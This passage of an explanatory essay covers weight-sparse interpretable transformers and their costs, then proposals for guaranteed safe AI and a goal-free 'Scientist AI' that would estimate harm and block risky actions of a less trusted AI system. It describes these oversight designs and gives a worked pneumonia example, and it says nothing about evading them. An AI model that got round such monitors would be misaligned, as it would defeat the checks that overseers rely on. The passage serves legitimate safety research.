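
Readability requires a much larger sacrifice here than in a concept bottleneck. In a model of a given size, using fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the team has had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call the models extremely inefficient and doubt that such models will ever match the leading ones. A chip that multiplies whole tables of weights does about a thousand multiplications for each nonzero weight if only one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

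Reading the circuits also takes time. The researchers chose three that looked simple and worked through them by hand, which took about a day each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

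Gao and colleagues also want to use sparse models to explain existing ones. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with mappings that convert each model's internal values into the other's. Their results are preliminary, and the sparse model would again be a stand-in that might work differently from the original.

### Safety proposals that need a model of the world

Other researchers want a readable model of the world in which an AI system acts, and would accept a system whose own workings are opaque. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, set out a family of proposals they call *guaranteed safe AI*. These have three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier tries to prove that the system will meet the specification if the world model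 is right. The proof may be of a limit on risk, such as

$$P(\text{harm}\mid \text{action},\text{world model})\le 0.0001$$

In 2025 Bengio and another group of colleagues proposed a *Scientist AI*, which would have no goals of its own. It would come up with theories that explain its data and answer questions by weighing them:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{action})=\sum_T P(T\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{action},T)$$

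One use would be to check the actions of a less trusted AI system and block any that seemed too risky.

The pneumonia records show why keeping several theories could help. Asthmatics in hospital rarely died, either because asthma protects people or because they got intensive care. Suppose 5% would die at home under the first theory and 20% under the second. If both theories fit the records equally well and nothing else favours either, the estimated risk of death at home is 12.5%. A system with a risk limit of 10% would therefore not send them home, but it would if it used only the first theory. The method works only if the program generates the second theory.

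The main objection to both proposals is that a model of a complicated world may be too large to read or too crude to use. ECMWF's physical model is already too large for anyone to follow a whole forecast, and it covers only the weather. Checking whether an AI system's advice might lead someone to hurt themselves would require a model of human behaviour. Readable theories of human behaviour are short but miss a lot, as the comparison with Centaur showed, and Centaur is opaque. A valid proof based on a crude model can still reach false conclusions about the world.

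Defenders of transparent models can reasonably answer that a crude model is good enough if it errs toward caution. For example, a self-driving car can keep a safe distance by assuming that the car ahead might brake as hard as possible at any moment, without predicting what its driver will do. This works for a narrow task with a clear danger, but a system that had to assume the worst about everything would rarely be allowed to act.

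The other answer is that a program checks the proof, so the world model doesn't have to be short enough for one person to read. People would still have to check that the model is true, and for a large model they would probably need to leave most of that checking to other AI systems. Guide Labs has already had to do this on a small scale. Its library contains 33,732 concepts, and people compared the names of 34.
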